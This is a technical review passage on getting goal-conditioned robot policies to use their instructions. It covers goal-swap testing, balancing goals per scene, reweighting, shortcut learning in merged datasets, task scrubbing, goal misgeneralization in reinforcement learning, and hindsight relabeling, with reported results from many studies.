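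Editing could create candidate distractors if the recordings already contained different movements in matching scenes. Suppose the arm reaches left in one recording and right in another, with the same camera position and background. An editor could paint a mug on the left and a bowl on the right in both, and label the first "pick up the mug" and the second "pick up the bowl". The opening images would match, but the movements would differ. If there is no second movement, someone has to record one or generate it, as Glossop and colleagues do with CAST. They also tried CAST in manipulation scenes with distractors.

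Later projects generate much of this variety in simulators, where a program can produce new movements as well as new images. Zhao and colleagues tested whether simulated data helps a real robot find one of five objects among at least five similar distractors. π0.5 reached the right object in 19 of 50 trials after training on 200 real demonstrations and in 26 after training on 200 simulated ones, but this difference could be due to chance. After training on 2,000 simulated and 200 real demonstrations, it reached the right object in 34 trials. That gain is probably real, but it may come from more data or a wider range of objects as well as from the distractors.

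### Robustness to clutter or use of the goal

A policy may succeed more often in cluttered scenes only because it has learned to ignore clutter. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, has a setting that randomises clutter along with lighting, textures and camera position. Jiang and colleagues replaced its instructions with random sentences. π0.5 kept 67% of its usual success rate in clean scenes and 66% in randomised ones, so it could still work out many tasks in clutter without a valid instruction. FastWAM, a world action model, kept 55% in clean scenes and 42% in randomised ones. It may have relied more on the instruction in randomised scenes, or the random sentences may have disrupted it more there.

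A better test is to ask for each object in turn from the same starting state. Li and colleagues did this in ten ManipScope scenes and counted a state as a success only if the policy first moved the right object under every instruction. If a scene has k candidates, a policy that ignores the instruction and picks at random will succeed with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^k = k^{-k}$$

which is 25% for two candidates and 3.7% for three. A policy that always picks the same object will never succeed.

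Ten policies trained on RoboTwin demonstrations succeeded on 3.9% of 1,000 combinations of policy and starting state, while choosing at random would succeed on 16%. In 68% of the combinations, the policy moved the same object first regardless of the instruction. An agent built on GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, succeeded on 44 of 50 states, so the instructions were clear and the tasks were feasible.

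Testing with one instruction per scene would have hidden this problem. When asked for the smaller of two blocks, the policies moved it first in 89% of runs, which looks like good instruction following, but they moved the larger block first in only 8% of runs when asked for that one.

The training data is a likely explanation. RoboTwin's block tasks put several blocks on the table and vary their positions widely, but each task has one fixed goal, so the instruction never determines which block to move. In the tasks with a red block, the scripted demonstrations always move it first. When Li and colleagues asked for the blue block in two of these training tasks, five of the six policies that had reproduced their published success rates never moved it first in 100 runs.

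The same data didn't produce this habit in every policy. In a new scene with three coloured blocks, LingBot-VA followed all three instructions from each of ten starting states, and π0.5 did so from six of them. Li and colleagues suggest adding demonstrations in which the instruction determines which object to handle and each object is the first target equally often.

To measure the effect of candidate distractors, which are targets in other demonstrations, a builder could train two policies on the same objects and layouts. One would train on 100 demonstrations of a single target among five other objects, and the other on 100 demonstrations divided among all six objects as targets. Testing both policies on the original target among unfamiliar objects would measure robustness to clutter, and asking for each of the six objects in turn would measure use of the goal. Inert distractors, which are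 never targets, might improve robustness as much as candidates do, but they should do little to improve use of the goal.

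## Balancing how often each goal appears in each scene

An agent can usually guess the goal from the scene alone if operators nearly always ask for the same object, even if every object on the table is the target in some recordings. Dataset builders therefore have to control p(g|s), the share of recordings in scene s that have goal g.

Equal totals over a whole dataset don't achieve this, because each task may still keep to its own scenes.

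*CUPID* (2025), which presents a method for choosing which demonstrations to keep, describes a real robot that had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The training data had equal numbers of both movements, but each was more common with one background colour. In front of the white background, which mostly appeared with horizontal pulls, the policy often pulled horizontally and made the top book fall. The policy had no goal input, so it was using the background as a substitute for the stacked book, not for an instruction. It succeeded in 44% of trials, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis covering the same experiment. Filtering out demonstrations that contributed to failure, notably horizontal pulls in front of white, raised success to 84%.

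### Weighting the recordings

If the recordings already exist, a builder can multiply each one's training loss by a weight. For a scene with k goals, the weight that balances them is

$$w(g,s)=\frac{1/k}{p(g\mid s)}$$

Suppose a scene has 90 recordings with the mug as the goal and 10 with the bowl. Each mug recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each bowl recording gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Both goals then have a total weight of 50, so a policy that ignores the goal can be right on at most half of the weighted data, compared with 90% of the unweighted data.

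The cost is that a few recordings now dominate the training. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted recordings that would give equally reliable averages. In the example it is 100²/277.8, or 36. The table compares weighting with the cruder method of discarding surplus recordings of the common goal.

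| Split of 100 recordings | Weights | Effective sample size | Left after discarding the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1 and 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.67 and 2 | 75 | 50 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.56 and 5 | 36 | 20 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.51 and 50 | 4 | 2 |

Even 36 is a flattering figure for the bowl. The policy still has only ten examples of how to grasp it, whatever their weight.

A builder can draw the rare recordings more often during training instead of changing the loss. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that the two methods are equivalent in expectation.

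However, weights can become less effective in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights matter early in training but have less effect once a network can separate the training examples. This makes sense, because when a network fits a recording almost perfectly, its loss is near zero, and multiplying that by 5 changes very little. A network could reach that point by memorising the ten bowl recordings and going for the mug everywhere else.

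*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that in very large models, giving rare groups more weight failed, but discarding some data from common groups worked. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), however, found that although balancing classes by weighting or repeated sampling could lose its benefit as training went on, whether discarding data did better depended on how the groups were made up, and combining methods could outperform both.

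These experiments used classifiers, mostly of images and text. A robot policy rarely fits its noisy demonstrations exactly, so the weights should still have some effect. However, a builder who relies on them should run a goal-swap test both early and late in training.

### Pairs that nobody recorded

If a scene has 100 recordings of the mug and none of the bowl, the formula divides by zero. With no bowl recording to weight, repeat or keep, none of these methods can add that goal to the scene. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes the same obstacle for training pairs that keep an image and change its instruction, because there may be no demonstration of the action the new instruction requires.

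Giving more weight to whole scenes, or to whole laboratories' data, doesn't help either, because it changes how often the policy trains on each scene but not the split of goals within it.

Randomising the goal per scene instead of per recording has the same result. Ji and colleagues randomly chose which goal to demonstrate in each of their 50 two-goal scenes, then kept that goal for every recording of the scene. Each scene therefore had 0 bits of goal entropy, and the models rarely achieved the other goal. Drawing a goal for each recording would have given each scene about 1 bit.

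### Drawing the next task at random

It is better to balance the goals while recording. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) describe in *DROID* how they did this for 76,000 real-robot demonstrations. Fifty people followed the same procedure to collect the data, using robot arms on wheeled desks.

1. The collector moves the robot to a new scene, preferably one with clutter and several interesting tasks, and sets up the cameras.
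2. The collector enters all the tasks that the scene allows into a program, by choosing from a list or typing them in.
3. Before each episode, the program draws one of those tasks at random, and the collector demonstrates it.
4. From time to time, the program also asks for a random change to the scene, such as moving a camera, changing the lighting, or adding or removing an object.

A collector typically records up to 100 demonstrations in a scene, which takes about 20 minutes, before moving on.

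Khazatsky and colleagues introduced the random draw so that collectors wouldn't favour easy tasks or nearby objects. A random draw also keeps changes that nobody notices, such as moving shadows, from predicting the task, whereas weighting can correct only for labelled features of the scene.

If a program picks one of ten tasks at random for each of 100 episodes, each task comes up ten times on average, and usually between 7 and 13 times. Shuffling a list that contains each task ten times would make every count exactly ten.

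The draw controls which tasks collectors attempt, but the dataset can end up with a different mix. Collectors recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations and about 16,000 failed ones. If hard tasks fail more often, they will be rarer among the successes. The state of the scene can also rule out tasks, since "close the drawer" makes sense only when the drawer is open. If collectors leave the drawer as it was at the end of the last episode, the agent can infer part of the goal from the image.

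DROID's effect on instruction following is unclear. Khazatsky and colleagues report that adding it to training improved performance by 20% on average compared with using earlier datasets. But they trained a separate policy for each test task, on demonstrations of that task mixed with DROID, so a policy could do well by always attempting that task.

### Merging datasets from different laboratories

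Much of the data for robot policies comes from merging collections that laboratories recorded separately. The largest open merged dataset, Open X-Embodiment (OXE), has over a million recordings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues examined 27 of OXE's sub-datasets. Of 182,158 task instructions, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of sub-dataset pairs shared any. The low overlap partly reflects wording, since two laboratories may describe the same task differently, but the images also fell into separate clusters.

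Such a collection can contain thousands of tasks and still leave little uncertainty about the goal once the scene is known. Xing and colleagues gave three policies trained on OXE the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

#### What the theory says

Xing and colleagues divide what varies in a dataset into task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant factors v, such as the camera viewpoint. They assume that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset, and measure how strongly the two are linked in the merged data by

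$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no tasks and no viewpoints in common. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, and this is 1 bit of information about the task. The measure works out as

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of u and v within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within sub-datasets weakens the shortcut.

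The measure works for variety in tasks but less well for variety in viewpoints. If each sub-dataset has four viewpoints but only one task, the measure falls to 1/2, even though any viewpoint still identifies the task with certainty. The conditional entropy H(g|o) is safer to use here because it stays at zero until a second task appears.

Their other result is an upper limit on the measure when the sub-datasets overlap. The limit is zero when the sub-datasets contain all the same tasks and viewpoints, but it can't hold in general. Suppose laboratory 1 records task A in 90% of episodes and, independently, uses the left camera in 90%, with task B and the right camera making up the rest. Laboratory 2 records as many episodes with the opposite preferences. Both tasks and both cameras occur in both laboratories, so the limit is zero. But 82% of the left-camera recordings in the merged data show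 task A, and the camera provides 0.32 bits of information about the task. Laboratories therefore need to record the same tasks in similar proportions.

#### Controlled experiments

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO-Spatial by pairing each of two sets of bowl positions with its own range of camera viewpoints, using 200 demonstrations per task. They then tested the policies on each set of positions from the other set's viewpoints. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, every policy failed completely, including π0, which had already trained on a large amount of robot data. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together raised success rates above zero.

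More viewpoints could also do harm. When the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, one for each of ten tasks, the success rate of MiniVLA, a VLA with under a billion parameters, dropped to zero in the swapped tests. Each viewpoint now identified its task with no uncertainty, whereas if five tasks had shared each of the two viewpoints, knowing the viewpoint would have left 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the task.

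These simulated experiments test finding the bowl more than following the instruction. Xing and colleagues removed one of the suite's two bowls, so the only bowl in view was always the right one, and a policy could succeed by going to it while ignoring the instruction.

The same correlations arise by accident in OXE. In one sub-dataset recorded with a UR5 arm in Berkeley, people moving about changed the background at the same times as the task changed. Choosing the task at random for each episode would have prevented this. In Language Table, another sub-dataset, the lighting changed occasionally, but this did no harm because the changes were independent of the task.

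#### Building a bridge between datasets

On a real robot, Xing and colleagues put a tissue bag and a snack bag on a table with a plate. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting the tissue bag on the plate, all with the left camera, and 20 of putting the snack bag on it, all with the right camera. After fine-tuning π0 on these demonstrations, they gave it each instruction with the other camera's view. Human judges scored each trial from video, giving 1 if the robot clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if it was ambiguous and 0 if the robot attempted the right one. The table shows the average score and the success rate, with two ways of improving the data.

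| Training data | Wrong-task score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Each bag from its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |
| The same, plus a third object recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |

The generated views fill in the missing pairs of camera and instruction, which weighting can't do. This works because changing the viewpoint doesn't change the movement the robot has to make.

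The result with the third object is more surprising because the original pairs are still missing. The policy had no demonstrations of the snack bag from the left camera, yet it could usually do the task from there. With a third object, each camera view has two possible instructions, so the policy has to use the instruction in both views. It can then apply what it learned about the snack bag from the other camera. A builder may therefore not need to record every pair, as long as every view has more than one goal. With ten trials per condition, chance could explain the gap between 55% and 75%, but it is a less likely explanation for the improvement over 20%.

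Xing and colleagues edited the images in datasets where each object has its own setting. They cut out the target, pasted an object from the other setting in its place, and put the target back elsewhere as a distractor. In a real-robot test where a banana and a watermelon each had their own camera and background, this lowered the wrong-task score from 0.8 to 0.25. In simulation, the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.68, so the edits left much of the shortcut in place.

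### Making the scene less informative during training

If a builder can't add or edit recordings, another option is to make the network's picture of the scene a less reliable guide to the task. Gerigk and colleagues propose a way of doing this called task scrubbing. They attach a small classifier to the network's image features and train it to guess the task. The features receive the classifier's training signal with its sign reversed, so they change in ways that make the guess harder. The total loss is

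$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where w sets the strength of the scrubbing. The image still contains the cue, and a fresh classifier trained afterwards can still recover the task from the features. But because the features keep shifting during training, the instruction becomes the steadier source for the policy to learn from.

Gerigk and colleagues tested scrubbing on their two LIBERO-Spatial tasks with different camera viewpoints, and on two other set-ups with planted cues. In RoboTwin, a robot had to put a block on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right, and the background was brown for left and white for right. In the other set-up, a real robot had to put a cup on the left or the right, and the cup was purple for left and green for right. In a harder version of the cup test, a blue towel also hung in the background whenever the cup had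 to go on the left.

The table gives the simulated results as percentages, averaged over three training runs, before and after scrubbing. "Crossed" means the cue pointed to the wrong task, and "usual" means it matched the instruction, as in training.

| Cue | Policy | Success, crossed | Took the shortcut, crossed | Success, usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
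| Viewpoint | MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| Viewpoint | π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| Viewpoint | π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| Background | SmolVLA | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
| Background | π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| Background | π0.5 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

Using a more capable vision-language model doesn't prevent the shortcut. Of the models that Gerigk and colleagues put into SmolVLA, Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark scores, but the resulting policy often took the shortcut. SmolVLA itself avoided the shortcut, but before scrubbing it rarely succeeded at the task when the cue was wrong.

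Scrubbing was least reliable for π0.5. With the viewpoint cue, it worked in two of three runs, but in the other the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Scrubbing also made π0.5 succeed much less often than usual.

On the real robot, scrubbing raised the success rate of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model from 0% to 100% when the cup's colour and the towel were both misleading. When only the colour was misleading, the model succeeded in 57.5% of trials without scrubbing, so the strength of a cue matters as well as its presence.

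Gerigk and colleagues chose w separately for each policy and setting, partly by looking at success in crossed trials. A builder who has no crossed scenes can't do that, and Gerigk and colleagues describe choosing w from ordinary trials alone as an open problem. A builder who can stage crossed scenes for testing may find it simpler to record a few demonstrations there than to use scrubbing. The method was also tested only on pairs of tasks.

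### How many disambiguating scenes are enough

A builder may be unable to balance every scene, so it matters whether balancing a few is enough. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Most of the agents studied had one fixed goal and no goal input, and the experiments tested whether they learned to pursue that goal or something that usually occurred alongside it. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of whether an agent will read an instruction.

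In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behavior, and larger shares reduced it further.

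The levels don't need to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of disambiguating levels from 0.001% to 10%. When they drew levels at random, a simulated mouse kept running to the corner of its maze unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. An agent in a game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough for the mouse to learn to go for the cheese. So the 2% from CoinRun isn't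 a general rule.

They also prove that small shares can fail. An agent that always runs to the corner is optimal on all but a share α of the levels, so if returns lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best possible average can therefore produce that agent.

#### Choosing levels by regret

Their remedy is to pick levels on which the agent falls furthest short. The regret of a policy π on level θ is

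$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where V is the expected return. An agent that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A program that keeps replaying high-regret levels will thus show the agent more and more of the rare levels that expose the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible, the agent is within ε of optimal on any mix of levels, however rare the disambiguating ones were.

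Real training methods only approximate this. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were disambiguating. The strongest method, which also edited levels and was given the best possible score on each, worked in all three games at every share of disambiguating levels above zero. A more realistic version estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved so far. In the game with keys and chests, this version did worse than drawing levels at random, probably because the agent seldom did well on the rare disambiguating levels, so the estimates there were too low.

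If there are no disambiguating levels, neither replay nor weighting can make them more frequent. In that case, selection by regret worked only if the program's edits could create such levels.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) applies selection by regret to agents that do have a goal input. The agents move through grid worlds and receive tasks such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Drawing the task and the level independently would keep the level from revealing the task, but most such pairs are impossible, and agents trained on them solved almost nothing. Selecting pairs by regret worked far better, because an impossible task has no regret. One could also draw only tasks that involve objects present in the level, as DROID's collectors do in effect, but some of those tasks would still be impossible, for instance if a key is out of reach.

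#### From levels to demonstrations

If only a small share of scenes are balanced, training gives the agent a weak incentive to use the goal. When 2% of scenes have two equally common goals and the rest have one, a policy that ignores the goal can still be right 99% of the time. In a set of 1,000 demonstrations, that 2% is only 20 recordings, whereas a game can generate new levels throughout training.

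A policy that can recognise the balanced scenes may learn to use its goal input only there. Xie and Alanwar's policy, which trained on both balanced and unbalanced scenes, could tell them apart by sight and followed changed instructions only in scenes with several goals. In CoinRun, levels with a moved coin otherwise look like the rest, so the agent can't learn to attend to the coin only in those levels. A builder who can balance only some scenes should therefore spread them across all the rooms, cameras and tables in the dataset instead of recording them in one place.

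## Relabeling trajectories with the goals they achieved

Hindsight relabeling replaces the goal of a recorded trajectory with one that the trajectory achieved. It can add goals that nobody pursued, which balancing can't, because a recording often shows how to reach goals that aren't in its label. For example, if a robot tries to put a mug on a shelf but leaves it on the edge of the table, the recording still shows how to put a mug on the edge of the table.

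### Hindsight experience replay

The method became popular in reinforcement learning as a way to give agents more rewards to learn from. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches its goal. If it never gets there, every action looks equally bad and the agent learns almost nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) solved this problem with the following procedure.

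1. Draw a starting state and a goal g, and let the agent act for one episode.
2. Store every transition in a memory, the replay buffer. A transition consists of a state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward.
3. Pick a state that the agent reached during the episode and find a goal g′ that this state satisfies. If the task is to push a box to a target, g′ is simply the position of the box in that state.
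4. Recompute the rewards as if g′ had been the goal all along, and store a second copy of the transitions with g′ and the new rewards.
5. Train on random batches from the buffer, which now holds both kinds of transition.

The last step needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or for a different goal. Relabeling is valid here because the goal affects which action the agent picks but not what that action does to the world.

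One way to pick g′ is the "final" strategy, which uses the last state of the episode. Another is the "future" strategy, which draws k random states that came after the transition in the same episode. "Future" worked best with k at 4 or 8. At k = 4, four-fifths of the buffer has relabeled goals. Performance fell when k rose above 8, because too few transitions kept their original goals. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for agents that plan in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

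Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested hindsight replay on a puzzle. The agent starts with a random string of n bits, flips one bit per step, and must reach a random target string. With 50 bits there are more than 10¹⁵ strings, so an agent will practically never find the target by chance. DQN, a standard algorithm, solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits without hindsight replay and up to 50 bits with it.

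They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and lift a box to a point in the air. Their algorithm solved none of these tasks without hindsight replay, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. When they moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

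In all these tasks, a program sampled the target independently of the starting state, so the scene didn't reveal the goal. An agent had to use its goal input to succeed, with or without relabeling.

Relabeling itself does create some pressure to use the goal. The algorithms learn a function Q(s, a, g), which estimates the future reward for taking action a in state s with goal g. After relabeling, the same transition can appear with a reward of 0 for one goal and −1 for another, and a function that ignores the goal can't fit both. This forces the estimated rewards to depend on the goal, but the best action may still be the same for every goal.

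### Relabeled trajectories as demonstrations

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses no rewards. A trajectory that misses its intended goal still demonstrates how to reach the state where it ended, and each piece of it demonstrates how to reach that piece's last state. Every pair of an earlier and a later state therefore gives one training example: the earlier state, the action taken there, the later state as the new goal, and the number of steps between the two. A trajectory of T states contains T(T − 1)/2 such pairs, or 1,225 if it has 50 states. The policy learns to imitate the recorded action given the state and the new goal. The agent then draws another goal, acts, relabels the new trajectory and trains again on everything it has collected.

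This method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), roughly matched or outperformed two reinforcement learning methods, one of which used hindsight replay, on most of five simulated tasks. It learned much more slowly when a fixed policy collected all the data, which is closer to training on a finished dataset.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a fixed dataset can be enough under two strong conditions. The environment must be deterministic, and the policy that collected the data must have had some chance of taking every action in every state. Human demonstrations of a few tasks are far from meeting the second condition.

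### Learning from play

People can produce more varied data if nobody gives them a task. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019), operators controlled a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. They did whatever interested them and never reset the scene. A program then cut random windows of about a second from the recordings and used the last state of each window as that window's goal.

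In the same collection time, play covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as demonstrations of 18 set tasks. A single policy trained on about seven hours of play succeeded in 85.5% of trials on the 18 tasks. Eighteen separate policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. When trained on 30 minutes of play, the single policy reached 71.8%, although the demonstrations had taken about 90 minutes to collect.

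These figures come from policies that received exact object positions instead of images. The separate policies had no goal input, so the comparison mainly reflects how broad the data is. Still, a single policy could hardly have performed 18 tasks at the same desk without using its goal.

In play data, unlike in most task demonstrations, the same start and end can come with quite different movements. An operator may place a ball in a cup, toss it in or bounce it in. This makes H(a|g,o) high, and a simple policy may average the movements into one that doesn't work. To handle this, Lynch and colleagues added a network that compresses each window into a short code, the latent plan, and gave the policy this code along with the goal. At test time, a second network proposes a plan from the current state and the goal. *DreamFormer* (2026), a method for language-conditioned manipulation, still discusses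 the same problem.

### When relabeling makes the goal informative

Suppose a robot has driven down a corridor to a junction 100 times and always turned left, passing a lift, a printer and a kitchen after the turn. If a program relabels each recording with one of these three places at random, the dataset has three equally common goals at the junction, or 1.58 bits of goal entropy. But the robot turns left for all three, so H(a|o) is zero. I(a;g|o) is therefore also zero, and a policy that ignores its goal predicts every turn correctly.

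If the robot turned left 50 times and right 50 times, and the rooms on the left differ from those on the right, the relabeled goal gives 1 bit of information about the turn. The table shows these cases and some intermediate ones, and its last four rows assume one room on each side.

| Turns in the recordings | New goal | Goal entropy at the junction | Information about the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
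| 100 left | Lift, printer or kitchen | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| 90 left, 10 right | Room on the side taken | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50 left, 50 right | Room on the side taken | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 50 left, 50 right | Charging dock where every trip ends | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 50 left, 50 right | The room in half the cases, the dock in the other half | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Relabeling can therefore only expose variety that already exists in the robot's behaviour. It also carries over any imbalance in the recordings (second row). If all trips end at the same dock, choosing goals with the "final" strategy discards the difference between left and right, while the "future" strategy keeps part of it.

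The same reasoning applies if a laboratory has fifty recordings of "open the cabinet" in one scene. A program can relabel them with "reach for the handle", "grasp the handle" or an image of the half-open door. These are stages of the same movement, so a policy can still open the cabinet without using its goal input.

Hindsight replay and GCSL avoid this problem because their agents keep collecting new trajectories. An agent that explores will sometimes turn right by accident, and relabeling makes that trajectory an example of how to reach the rooms on the right. In play data, the variety comes from the operator's curiosity. A builder with a finished dataset can't add variety in either way, so they should check whether similar observations lead to different actions before relabeling.

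### Descriptions of the achieved goal

A program can read a box's position from a simulator, but a person or system must describe an outcome in words to turn it into an instruction.

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used a "teacher", a program with access to the simulator's internal state, in the Doom world of Chaplot and colleagues. If the instruction is "Go to the armor" and the agent reaches a blue torch, the teacher supplies the instruction "Go to the blue torch" and a reward. In a room with seven objects, agents trained with a teacher succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 8% for agents trained without one. The result was similar when the teacher gave advice only during the first 1% of training.

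Agents did equally well in that test when each instruction was an arbitrary code instead of a sentence, so they had to tell instructions apart but didn't have to understand the words. On harder instructions that could combine two targets, agents given codes succeeded in 24% of trials, while agents that read the words succeeded in 97%.

Chan and colleagues also found that relabeling trajectories only with the goals they achieved wasn't enough. They needed a second teacher that named a goal the agent had not achieved and attached a negative reward. A likely reason is that if every description comes with a success, an agent can predict the reward without reading the description. When the same trajectory is also paired with a false description, the agent has to use the description to predict the reward.

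#### Learning to write the descriptions

Outside simulators, no program can look up what happened. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to write the instructions, using only the agent's own successes. Whenever the agent completes its instruction, the final state and the instruction become a training pair. After learning from enough pairs, the network writes new instructions for failed episodes.

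Their agent had to fetch one of ten objects in a grid world, following instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". Relabeling began after 1,000 successes, when the network described only about 18% of outcomes correctly. Its accuracy later reached 78%. By then the agent was doing nearly as well as one given perfect descriptions, which picked the right object about 40% of the time. An agent trained without relabeling succeeded only about 10% of the time, even after five million steps.

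#### Describing play

In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) showed annotators short video clips of play and asked them to write the instruction they would give to get from the first frame to the last. The annotators described less than 1% of the data, and the rest kept goal images as labels.

Lynch and Sermanet trained a single policy on both image goals and sentences, with a separate encoder for each. Both encoders turn a goal into the same kind of code, which the policy acts on. Each training step uses a batch with image goals and a batch with sentences, so the policy learns most of its movements from images and the sentence encoder only has to learn to produce the codes for those movements. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that worked from camera images.

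| Training data | Goal at test time | One task | Four tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks | Sentence | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| The same amount of play | Sentence | 47.1 | 25.0 |
| All the play | Image | 66.4 | 53.0 |
| All the play | Sentence | 68.6 | 52.1 |
| All the play, with a pretrained language model | Sentence | 74.1 | 61.8 |

The first two rows are the most useful for a dataset builder because they use the same network and amount of data. Play data more than doubled the success rate. Some of the gain probably comes from practice at recovering from mistakes and moving from one task to the next, since Lynch and Sermanet saw clear differences in both. The comparison also can't rule out location lookup, because all the data comes from one simulated room where the drawer, the door and the buttons stay in place.

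### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models can now write such descriptions for large datasets. According to *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), an early system of this kind, DIAL, needed a fixed list of possible labels and a model fine-tuned on related robot data. The paper's method, TREAD, has three stages and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro without fine-tuning.

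1. The model sees the first image and the original instruction, and lists the sub-tasks, such as "grasp the white mug" and "place the white mug on the plate".
2. It watches the video and gives the time at which each sub-task starts and ends. A program cuts the recording at those points.
3. It rewrites each sub-task in several ways, using colours, shapes and positions that it can see in the image.

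Asking for the cuts without first listing the sub-tasks gave poor results.

Kuramshin and colleagues applied this to part of LIBERO and fine-tuned two policies, Octo and π0-FAST, on a mixture of the original and the new data. They then tested seven instructions from the training data in scenes where those instructions had never been used. A policy that repeated the task it was trained on in a scene would fail, so this is close to a goal-swap test. The table shows success rates in per cent, with 30 trials per task.

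| Policy | Training data | One-goal tasks | Two-goal tasks, at least one done | Two-goal tasks, both done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | Original | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Octo | With sub-tasks | 27 | 50 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | Original | 28 | 73 | 7 |
| π0-FAST | With sub-tasks | 31 | 82 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | With reworded sub-tasks | 34 | 82 | 0 |

Octo improved considerably, though its gains were a little smaller when the sub-tasks were reworded, at 15 and 30 percentage points over the original data. For π0-FAST, the gains on one-goal tasks are far too small to trust, given standard errors of 16 to 20 points. After training on the new data, neither policy ever completed both goals of a two-goal task.

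The junction example helps explain this mixed result. Cutting up a demonstration of "put the bowl in the drawer and close it" separates "close the drawer" from the longer instruction, but it doesn't add a new movement to the opening scene, where the arm still goes to the bowl. If the same short phrase then appears in several scenes, a policy is more likely to transfer the skill between them. That would explain the progress on single steps, but the policy still gets no practice at choosing between two tasks in one scene.

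Kuramshin and colleagues also tested familiar tasks with reworded instructions. On one-goal tasks, Octo rose from 82% to 91% and π0-FAST from 47% to 67%. But π0-FAST reached 77% when it trained on sub-tasks without the rewording, so it isn't clear that the extra wordings helped.

Glossop and colleagues trained a navigation policy only on hindsight labels, and it largely ignored language, so relabeling may achieve little on its own.

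### Goals that are too close or already met

A goal one or two steps ahead makes an easy example, and a policy trained only on easy examples won't learn to plan a longer route. GCSL did worse when Ghosh and colleagues allowed only goals up to three steps away. Drawing evenly from all 1,225 pairs of states in a 50-state trajectory gives mostly more distant goals, since only 144 of those pairs (12%) are three steps apart or less.

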